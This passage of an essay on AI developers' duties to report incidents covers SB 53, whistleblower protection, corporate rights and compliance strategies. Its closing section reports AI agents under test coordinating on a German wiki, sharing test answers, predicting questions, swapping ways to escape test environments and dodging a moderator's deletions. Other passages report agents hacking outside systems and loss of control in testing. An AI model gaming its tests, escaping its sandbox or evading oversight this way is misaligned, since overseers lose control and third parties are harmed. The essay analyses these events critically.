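If the managers vote on every question, Alder will conclude that both conditions hold and that it needn't report, which is a contradiction. They can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and accepting the conclusion that follows. Alder then decides to report, although two of its three managers think it doesn't have to. List and Pettit took cases like this to show that a group's decision isn't just a tally of its members' opinions. They thought a group could be responsible for a decision if it faced a morally significant choice, could understand and judge the options, and controlled which one it took. Alder seems to meet all three criteria.

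Other philosophers think only people can have duties. *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law* (Caulfield and Laufer, 2019) describes an early exchange. Patricia Werhane called corporations "secondary" moral agents, and worried that companies would escape blame for practices that nobody could trace to a particular person. Jan Garrett replied that one can in principle always divide the blame among people, even where a jury would hesitate to convict any of them. Pettit later argued, like Werhane, that blaming only individuals leaves a "responsibility deficit".

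Caulfield and Laufer object that proponents of the argument from the deficit start by wanting to hold companies responsible and then look for a theory that allows it. That criticism is fair. The voting example avoids it because it doesn't involve blame, but a sceptic can still say that the three people who chose the voting rule have the duty to follow it.

The two views lead to different conclusions when nobody at Alder sees the whole event. One engineer notices gaps in the log. Another sees an odd connection and assumes a colleague made it. A third ignores an automatic alert of a kind that has been wrong fifty times before. Each of them acts reasonably, and Alder never files a report. If companies can have duties, Alder failed in one, because it had all the facts and didn't put them together. If only people can have duties, the person at fault is probably the executive who should have set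 up a way to combine such alerts. If she had set up a sensible system and it failed anyway, nobody did wrong on this view.

Legislators don't have to settle whether a company is an agent in its own right. A company can act only through people, so even someone who believes in group agents should want a named officer to be responsible for reports. A company can miss a reportable incident because the work is divided among many people, which has little to do with incorporation. An unincorporated developer who employs 40 engineers could miss one too, since she can't read every log.

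The debate does affect the excuse of competitive pressure. Silver and Garofalo think a firm can use this excuse only if firms count as persons. They quote Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who told the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending before the 2008 crash, competitors would have taken its customers within a week. A bank may fail if it loses its customers, but its chairman keeps his life and liberty, so he can't claim the excuse for himself. A manager can't consistently say both that Alder is too abstract to have duties and that the market excuses Alder from them.

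### Employees who know something

The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger. The law protects employees who warn of a danger their employer has decided not to report, but it doesn't require them to do so.

SB 53 protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. It protects reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law only if they come from a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate. This list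 does not include journalists.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report and quarterly updates to its officers and directors, except any director the employee has accused.

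Suppose Alder's lawyers decide the near miss isn't reportable, and an engineer tells the Attorney General about it anyway. If she reasonably believes the law required a report, SB 53 protects her whatever her job is. If she accepts the lawyers' reading but thinks the public is in danger, it protects her only if she counts as a covered employee and the danger meets the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A contractor who ran the same test would probably have no protection in either case.

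The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts had protected contractors, board members and every employee, and that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 removed protection for most of them. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the paper that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would do. The law does protect employees who report a false statement or a missing safety framework before anyone is hurt, so the paper went too far in reporting that it protects them only after someone has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe.

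The critics are right about the main gap in SB 53, though. The law doesn't protect an engineer who reports a danger that might kill 40 people but breaks no rule. Federal laws on aviation, railways and cars protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which the Institute for Law & AI says also covers contractors and significant harm to even one person.

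Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. He said that letting too many people claim protection would lead to more unfair use of it, and that developers reasonably feared for their trade secrets. This would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is much weaker against protecting reports to the Attorney General, especially since the text published by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

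The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, an amount Alder earns in less than three minutes. An employee who loses her job can also sue for damages, and the employer then has to prove that it had another reason to dismiss her. The threat of a lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, but she may have to live without a salary during the case. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff had stood to lose all their equity in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it.

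These risks matter morally. A junior engineer who has told her manager about the near miss, and whose visa depends on her job, has done much of what anyone could ask. The executive who decides whether Alder reports has more power and information and usually risks less by doing the right thing, so she can't use the engineer's silence to excuse her own.

Clara's engineers have the same protection against retaliation as Alder's, because she too is a frontier developer. But she has no board, and SB 53 doesn't require her to run an anonymous reporting channel. An engineer who thinks Clara is wrong to keep quiet has nobody above Clara to complain to, so has reason to go to the state sooner.

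### The right to stay silent, and privacy

Suppose prosecutors suspect a crime and demand both developers' records. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government can't force a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court held that corporations don't have this privilege. The Justice Department (2019), opposing an appeal over grand jury subpoenas, cited a court decision that applied the same rule to limited liability companies.

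Even a company's sole owner can't refuse to hand over its records on the ground that doing so would incriminate him. A businessman made that argument in *Braswell v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988. The Court ruled five to four that he held the records for his companies and had to produce them, although it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he was the one who had handed them over. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the case, the Court would have agreed with him if he had run the business as a sole proprietor.

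Alder's chief executive therefore has to hand over Alder's logs, while Clara may be able to refuse if the act of producing hers would itself incriminate her. The law is less certain for someone who has left Alder with copies of its files. *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025) describes a split among federal appeals courts over whether the corporate rule still applies to former employees.

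Clara's privilege doesn't protect the contents of papers she wrote voluntarily, and it may not excuse her from filing an incident report. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names. Four of the justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers and aimed to regulate traffic rather than to catch criminals. Similar reasoning could apply to SB 53. But SB 53 also requires a short statement of what happened, which could reveal much more than a name, so Clara would have a stronger argument for invoking the privilege than the driver did.

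Companies also have weaker privacy rights than citizens. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers objected when the Federal Trade Commission ordered them to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that an agency may check whether a corporation is following the law without suspecting it of anything, and that corporations can't claim the same privacy as individuals. The agency's demand only has to be within its powers, reasonably definite and relevant to its inquiry. A demand for a routine report on an incident or on training compute would easily meet that test.

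There are good reasons to treat people differently from companies. The privilege against self-incrimination spares a person from having to choose between accusing herself, lying under oath and going to jail for refusing to answer. Privacy protects her home, friendships and private thoughts. These reasons have little to do with a server log, whoever owns the server. Alder's lack of these rights removes some possible objections to a reporting law, but it doesn't give Alder a duty to report. Clara's rights don't release her from the duty to warn the hospital, which she can do through a lawyer without saying who was at fault.

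The EU's Court of Justice gives companies slightly more protection than American courts do, but less than it gives individuals. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), it held that a company under investigation must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if the answers and documents help prove that it broke the law, but that officials can't force it to admit the violation. The court refused to apply this rule to an individual in *DB v Consob* (2021), where Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 after he put off a hearing about suspected insider dealing and then declined to answer questions. It held that a person may stay silent if his answers could lead to a punishment that is criminal in nature, which some administrative fines are, but that this right doesn't cover delaying tactics or refusing to attend a hearing.

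If the European Commission investigated the near miss, Alder would have to say how many chips it had used and when its monitor raised the alarm. It could decline to answer "Did you break the AI Act?" Clara could perhaps refuse the factual questions too, if a court decided that the Act's fines are criminal in nature. Their size suggests they might be, but no court has ruled on it.

### Free speech and forced disclosure

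A company and an individual developer can object on equal terms to a law that forces them to speak. The First Amendment protects both, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that the more relaxed standard for commercial speech also applies to both. Judges choose among three tests, which *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out.

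| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech in general | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

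*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report twice a year to the Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how often they had acted on each. The state argued that this was only a transparency measure, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said it mattered what companies had to disclose. Because these reports would reveal a company's opinions on bitterly disputed subjects, the court applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. It left open whether California could require a company to disclose its existing terms of service or describe how it enforces them.

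Other rulings on forced disclosure aren't easy to reconcile. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the same court blocked a law requiring online services to assess the risks their products pose to children. The court had earlier upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. Yet courts struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

If someone challenged SB 53 on these grounds, its rule on safety frameworks would be harder to defend than a requirement to report plain facts about an incident. The rule requires Alder to describe how it judges catastrophic risks, somewhat as the children's law required companies to judge harmful content, and Alder could argue that the two requirements are alike. California could answer that assessing whether a model can break into a network doesn't involve judging what other people say.

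The case to watch concerns AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than the one California wanted, and said there was "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

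Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though campaigners on California's side think xAI will probably lose. Some free-speech advocates also oppose xAI. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that courts should apply less strict review to laws that require accurate information about a product. xAI also claims that the law unconstitutionally takes its property by destroying the value of its trade secrets, a claim Clara could make as easily as a company could.

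A similar dispute over climate disclosure suggests that judges may distinguish between requiring companies to report facts and requiring them to report judgements. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261, which requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks, until it decides an appeal. *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the court left in force a companion law that requires companies to report their emissions. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges asked where standard factual data ends and a narrative based on judgement begins, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*.

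A constitutional right against compelled speech is valuable because it limits what the state may demand, but it doesn't determine what anyone owes to other people. If a court struck down all of SB 53, the hospital would still need to know about its password.

### Power over the rules

Most citizens have to accept the law as it is, but a frontier developer has ways to influence it. It can threaten to move its business elsewhere, often knows more about the technology than the officials who regulate it, and can spend heavily to influence the rules they write.

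The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 industry-side opponents of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Legislators then weakened SB 53 before it passed, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limiting the duty to report a model's theft to cases where someone is physically harmed. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The public can't find out who asked for each change because the Senate Rules Committee withheld communications with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, and he said he couldn't recall the details.

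In New York, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political committee that tried to weaken the RAISE Act. City & State New York reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. Companies also lobby for these laws. Anthropic hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, gave Wiener's office "technical assistance" on SB 53 and later endorsed it. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

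Lobbying isn't wrong in itself, since legislators who know little about training runs need to hear from people who do. Wiener, for example, wrote to several AI companies to ask for suggestions. But a company that lobbies takes on some duties. Suppose that, a month after the near miss, Alder's lobbyist tells a committee that models escape from test environments only in science fiction. She has misled the legislators about the question they are deciding, even if she broke no reporting rule. A company that successfully lobbied for a narrow definition of an incident also can't later cite that definition as proof that legislators thought the excluded incidents harmless.

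Abraham Singer and Amit Ron offer a general theory of such duties in their book *Everyone's Business*. ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, explains in a review of a lecture by Singer that they compare business leaders with public officials. Richard J. Daley, a mayor of Chicago, once defended giving a city contract to his son by saying that a father should help his children. A father should, but he shouldn't use his powers as mayor to do it. Similarly, society allows companies to pursue profit because this usually benefits everyone, so they shouldn't use their profits to corrupt the way society makes decisions. Singer and Ron think this applies even to a company with good motives, since it would still be replacing a democratic procedure with its private judgement. They also believe companies should make decisions with large public consequences openly, which counts against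 unexplained amendments in the last week of a legislative session.

Their argument applies to Clara too. Brockman's donations show that one rich person can do much of what a company does in politics. Clara can fund a political committee, hire lobbyists and move her computers to Nevada without a board's approval.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, a month after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it hadn't supported until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout model development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's definition of serious incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security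 controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

Some people suspected that the request would mainly hurt OpenAI's rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made the same argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules, writing to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

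How much a monitoring requirement protects large developers from competition depends on its cost and on who has to pay it. If monitoring cost $10 million a year, Alder would spend 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend 25%. But a start-up that had trained a model above 10^26 operations would already have spent about $175 million on the training run alone, assuming $2.50 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. A year of monitoring would add roughly 6% to that. Its model could also break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as Alder's could. The state could share monitoring software or help pay for it, which would be better than leaving the start-up's model unmonitored.

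A proposal can be right even if it benefits the company that makes it. Kimura thought the rules might both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on these bills and often criticises it, welcomed the specific request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI's sincerity is harder to judge. The company said its new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused some of its own training, so it was willing to accept some of the burden. But The Next Web reported that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor its models during training if California didn't change the law. A company that thinks such monitoring is necessary for safety has reason to do it even if the law doesn't require it. If it would act only once its rivals had to as well,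 it should say so. That is a respectable argument for a law, but a poor reason to leave its own models unmonitored in the meantime.

### Objections to the contrast

Companies consist of people. When prosecutors read Alder's messages, they also read what an engineer wrote to a colleague about her divorce. When a state tells a newspaper company what to print, it interferes with journalists and readers. The four dissenters in *Braswell* worried similarly that a man could lose a personal right because of how he had organised his business. He had chosen to incorporate and had gained limited liability, but it would be odd to think he had also agreed to give up every right he had as a person. A fair reporting law therefore requires companies to report facts about models, but not staff's names or private messages unless an investigator needs them.

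Arguments about corporate power also fit some developers badly. A laboratory with 15 staff and donated computing time might cross the American threshold without employing a single lobbyist. A run that crosses the lower EU threshold might cost only about $17 million, by the same arithmetic as before. Such a laboratory may have had no more say over the rules than an ordinary business does, and it shouldn't have to answer for what OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz did in Albany. Its incident reports still matter as much as anyone else's, because the harm an incident does to a hospital, for example, doesn't depend on how many lobbyists the developer employs.

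A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Their managers can't easily claim that their duty to shareholders prevents them from reporting a danger, because their charters require them to consider the public too.

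A good mission may also do harm by making managers trust their own judgement too much. If Alder's staff believe that Alder's lead over its rivals makes the world safer, they may easily believe that an embarrassing report would make it less safe. The law is right to give little weight to missions here. American courts deny the privilege against self-incrimination to labour unions as well as businesses, and SB 53's reporting rule makes no exception for nonprofits.

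### Which differences change the duty

Two of these differences make Alder's moral duty to report stronger than Clara's. Alder has more staff and money, so it can investigate and write up a near miss more easily. If it also helped to shape the law, it has less cause to complain about the result and more reason to be frank with the people who wrote it. Both differences are matters of degree, and Clara's duty would be as strong as Alder's if she had similar resources and influence over the law.

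A company's small size reduces its duties, but only for some tasks. A developer with 15 staff can fairly ask for a shorter form, more time for the full analysis or an exemption from yearly audits, but not to be excused from warning the hospital, which takes one phone call. Personal danger can also reduce an individual employee's duty, but not Alder's, and Alder can reduce that danger by promising not to punish anyone who speaks up.

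Incorporation matters much less than the legal cases might suggest. It determines which papers a prosecutor can demand and which questions an official can insist on, and it may give a company a further reason to respect the law that chartered it. But both developers put the same hospital at risk, and neither a charter nor a mission changes that. Both also have free speech rights. Officials can ask Alder's executives to file a report without first deciding whether the company is a moral agent. Whether a company can refuse to obey a law on grounds of conscience, as Clara might, is a separate question.

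A company's duty does last longer than a person's. If Alder's chief executive died a week after the near miss, Alder would still have the logs, the staff who can read them and eight days left to report, whereas if Clara died then, somebody would have to find her notes and decide to act on them.

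## Breaking a rule when it pays, and obeying only its wording

Managers who agree that their company should take reporting laws seriously can still mean different things by it. Some treat the fine as a price and report only when reporting costs less. Some practice literal compliance, doing only what the rule's wording requires. Others aim for compliance with purpose, trying to get the information to the people who need it even when the wording doesn't require it.

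Suppose an AI agent escapes a developer's test environment and runs on someone else's server for a weekend. The developer would gain $20 million by staying silent, because a large customer would delay a contract if it learned of the incident. Managers who treat the fine for not reporting as a price compare it with the $20 million. Managers who follow only the rule's wording check whether the event meets the definition of a reportable incident, and file nothing if it doesn't. Managers who care about the rule's purpose ask whether the server's owner or another developer could use the information.

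### The argument for paying the fine

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American scholars of law and economics, put the price view bluntly in a 1982 article on company takeovers. They argued that managers not only may but should break a regulatory rule when doing so is profitable, though they made an exception for laws against violence and other acts that are wrong whatever the law says.

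The idea resembles what lawyers call efficient breach of contract. A seller has promised a machine to one buyer, then gets an offer $500,000 higher from another. If breaking the first contract costs the first buyer $200,000 and the seller pays that, nobody is worse off and the seller is $300,000 ahead. Ostas (2004), in *Cooperate, Comply, or Evade?*, examines whether the same reasoning works for regulation. Applied to a reporting law, it goes like this:

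1. Legislators set the fine for breaking a rule equal to the harm that breaking it does.
2. If a company gains more than the fine by breaking the rule, it therefore gains more than other people lose.
3. So society as a whole is better off if the company breaks the rule and pays.
4. The company's shareholders are better off too, and managers work for them.
5. So the managers should break the rule.

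The view that a fine is simply the price of breaking a rule has some merit, because legislators can't foresee every case and a sensible rule will sometimes require something wasteful. A delivery firm whose vans stop in a loading zone for four minutes and get the occasional ticket does the city little harm. Nobody wants a company to spend $5 million to file a harmless form an hour earlier. On this view, managers can infer from the size of the fine how much effort the legislature wanted them to put into complying.

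### What the fines come to

A company that cares only about money will stay silent if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains from silence, p is the chance that it has to pay a fine, and F is the size of the fine. The table assumes a gain of $20 million, a first offence, and a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, gives the Californian maximum, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the European one.

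| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Maximum in this case | Silence stops paying if the chance of that fine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | $1 million | Never |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | Never |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 3.3% |
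| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | $1 million a day for failing to report | $60 million after 60 days | 33% |

Illinois also lets its Attorney General sue for civil penalties. In California, a developer that gained $20 million from a violation and was certain to get caught would pay $1 million and keep $19 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. To deter the developer, the state would have to count more than 20 violations if detection were certain, and more than 200 if the chance of a fine were one in ten. SB 53 has no rule for whether a report that is many days late counts as one violation or many.

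The European figure is $20 million divided by $600 million, which assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of that, a developer would gain by staying silent unless the chance of a fine was above 33%.

If exposure would cost the developer $100 million in business on top of any fine, hiding an incident in California would stop being profitable once the chance of exposure passed about 20%. Nearly all of the deterrence would then come from customers rather than the statute, but customers can only react to an incident if somebody finds out about it.

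### Why a fine for silence makes a bad price

The price argument works only if legislators set the fine equal to the harm, and in California they plainly didn't. SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, but its maximum fine is $1 million. Legislators cut that maximum by 90% before the bill passed, though the harm from an unreported incident hadn't changed. To work as a price, a fine must also account for offenders who aren't caught. If a company's silence does $50 million of expected harm and the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be $500 million.

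Law professor Cynthia Williams made a broader objection in "Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency" (1998). She argued that a prohibition records a democratic decision that some conduct shouldn't happen, and that the price theory treats it as an offer to sell permission. SB 53 requires developers to report and doesn't let them pay instead.

A small fine may not mean that legislators thought the offence minor. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Robert Hughes argued that laws can bind people morally even when penalties are rare, too slight to affect behaviour, or missing altogether. Officials may lack the staff to enforce a rule, or be unable to enforce it without prying into people's lives. He cited a 2006 estimate by the US tax authority that 54% of people who owe tax on income that nobody else reports misstate what they owe. The rest pay honestly, though they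 could probably get away with cheating. He also described a labour law under which an employer who withholds overtime pay risks only having to pay it later with interest. On the price view, employers would be free to borrow from their staff in this way.

Kent Greenfield, another law professor, argued in "Ultra Vires Lives!" (2001) that managers have no authority to break the law for profit. A state charters a company for lawful business, so shareholders can't authorise managers to do unlawful business on their behalf. Delaware's judges take a similar view. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, Judge Leo Strine wrote that Delaware law does not charter lawbreakers. A director who knowingly has the company break the law breaches a duty to it, even if the company makes money. This argument doesn't apply to Clara, the billionaire without a charter, but the objections about harm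 and democratic decisions apply to her as much as to anyone.

Reporting rules are also harder to enforce than parking rules. A warden can see a van in a loading zone, but the authorities often learn about an AI incident from the company that caused it. A developer that stays silent both commits the offence and lowers its chance of getting caught, so even the European threshold of 3.3% is less reassuring than it looks.

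Outsiders find some incidents. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a volunteer group called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. But the volunteers could mostly read only what the agents had posted, and couldn't tell whose agents they were.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, says he had similar trouble even with subpoenas. He sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports a further claim that the company answered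 subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are right, officials know the figure of 80 only because OpenAI told them.

The suit also weakens the price view because its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, and Bonta is asking for a court order as well as money. A developer that has budgeted $1 million for breaking a reporting rule can't avoid an order to change how it tests models by paying that amount.

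Ostas argues that managers should evade an immoral law, comply with a morally neutral one, and cooperate with the purpose of a just one. Applied to SB 53, that would mean sending the summaries of internal risks on the agreed schedule, and doing more than the minimum when someone steals a dangerous model. This seems about right, except that the executive who judges the law also bears the burden of obeying it. Hughes offers a useful check by arguing that a business should defer to any property rule that people could reasonably regard as just. Reasonable people disagree about which rules are just, and a business that followed only the property rules it thought just couldn't complain when others ignored its own property rights on the same ground. If managers extended Hughes's test to incident reporting, few could claim that the rule failed it.

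### When rivals break the rule

Some managers would like to obey the law but say they can't afford to while their competitors break it. Hughes argues that a firm must pay its taxes even if its rivals cheat. His argument covers laws that allocate money and physical resources, and a duty to report incidents isn't obviously a law of that kind. The other half of his article helps to classify it.

Hughes describes a city that limits parking on busy streets to one hour. A moving company ignores the limit, packs more deliveries into each trip and undercuts its competitors. Hughes thinks those competitors may be justified in ignoring the limit too. They need somewhere to park, but not the most efficient possible use of the kerb, so they can give up that benefit without contradicting themselves. They want to avoid losing customers to a firm that breaks the rules, not to take advantage of people who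 follow them.

He does not extend this permission to safety rules. Everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from others, so businesses must obey public safety regulations even under competitive pressure.

Reporting laws contain both safety rules and rules that are more like a one-hour parking limit. The duty to warn that someone has stolen a model's weights is a safety rule, because the warning protects people. The deadline for a routine summary is closer to the parking limit. If every other developer sends its summaries two weeks late and the state does nothing, a developer has some excuse for doing the same. But it isn't excused for hiding an escaped agent because its rivals hide theirs.

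A developer might also argue that an industry-wide habit has replaced the written rule. Hughes accepts that this can happen, citing a 1977 case study of Italy. The tax authorities there expected firms to understate their profits by 30% to 70%, and sent back bills several times larger than the tax the firms had declared. The return and the bill were opening offers in a negotiation. But the Italian officials took part in the custom, and a custom also needs acceptance in the wider community to replace a rule. A habit of vague reporting among five AI companies wouldn't meet that condition while legislators, watchdogs and the Attorney General objected to it.

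Hughes notes that a firm facing a cheating rival can sue, lobby for stricter enforcement or shame the offender in public instead of cheating too. He adds that businesspeople may be tempted to deceive themselves about whether an honest firm could survive. A frontier developer that has to spend $6,000 on a report may feel the same temptation, but it probably has little evidence that complying would put it out of business.

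Competitive pressure may lead a company to reinterpret a rule before it leads anyone to break one openly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as writing that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have had to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but a manager facing it could avoid a slowdown without breaking the rule by concluding that the rule didn't apply.

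### The case for stopping at the words

There are good reasons to let people rely on the literal wording of a law. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules should be public, clear and stable enough for people to plan around them. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that a criminal law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. A developer can fairly ask to know its duties before it spends $200 million on a training run.

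A law's purpose is harder to determine than its wording. Legislators may have wanted SB 53 to give officials early warning, to let the public judge the companies, or to gather evidence for later laws, and a company would write a different report for each aim. If the state could punish companies for failing to serve a law's purpose, a governor could choose whichever purpose let him punish a company he disliked.

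Vague words create the same danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this problem in the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June, which ties duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. "Loss of control" has no agreed test either. No company could be sure it had complied with such a law, so the state shouldn't punish one for a reasonable reading of it.

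These are good reasons to limit what the state may punish, but they don't settle what a company ought to do. The developer whose agent spent a weekend on someone else's server doesn't need to guess what the legislature intended, because it can send the report anyway and mark it as voluntary. A company unsure about a threshold can ask the regulator.

Following a law's wording also keeps managers from citing its purpose for their own convenience. A manager may argue that the law exists to keep people safe, that her model is safe, and that the report is therefore pointless. Her judgement is least reliable when she uses the purpose to justify doing less than the wording requires. A company should use a rule's purpose to add to what the wording requires. If it thinks the wording requires too much, it should say so openly and contest the requirement.

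### Keeping a training run just under the threshold

A developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then cuts it to 9.8 × 10^25 to stay below California's threshold. Whether this is wrong depends on what else changes.

If a smaller model is good enough for its customers, a company that stays below the reporting threshold to avoid paperwork is making a choice the threshold encourages, since legislators chose to exempt smaller runs. A factory that keeps its stock of a chemical below the amount that requires a permit has less of it on site, which makes its neighbours a little safer. A smaller training run also counts as a little safer under the law, which uses compute as its measure of risk.

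Suppose instead that the company takes 2.2 × 10^25 operations out of the training run and uses them to generate better training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The model and its dangers are much the same, and only the number compared with the threshold has changed. There is no sign that legislators meant to allow this, so although the company may win in court, it has defeated the rule's purpose.

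A developer that honestly wants to stay below the compute threshold will also leave some room for error. If its estimates are typically 10% off in either direction, a run estimated at 9.8 × 10^25 has roughly a 42% chance of having crossed the threshold. At an estimate of 8 × 10^25, the chance is under 1%.

xAI came just as close to a limit it had set for itself. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. If the test has 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves the score by about 1.6 points, so nobody could be confident that the model was under the limit. A week after setting the limit, xAI had released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the ground that the limit didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so at worst xAI broke its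 own promise.

One way to tell planning from evasion is to ask whether the company would mind explaining its decision to the regulator. A company could easily say that it didn't need a bigger model, but would have a much harder time admitting that it moved nearly a fifth of the work into data generation so that the regulator wouldn't count it.

### The German wiki

A company can also keep a rule from applying by choosing what to call an event. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found DSEwiki, a publicly editable German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a report by the Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers.

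The agents first managed to post on May 24. They left about 17,000 messages under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". They were working on timed tests that involved looking things up online, and they passed one another answers and links. Some tried to work out how the test software chose its questions so they could predict the next ones. They also shared ways to get out of their test environments and kept pages that helped them tell when their sessions were about to end.

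A moderator of the German wiki noticed the AI agents' activity in June and began deleting pages. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one agent then posted a way for the others to find a backup page. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode on September 5, 75 days later, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but that denial doesn't cover the executives. TNW writes that outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the activity, but the visits on June 21 suggest that someone at the company had noticed it.

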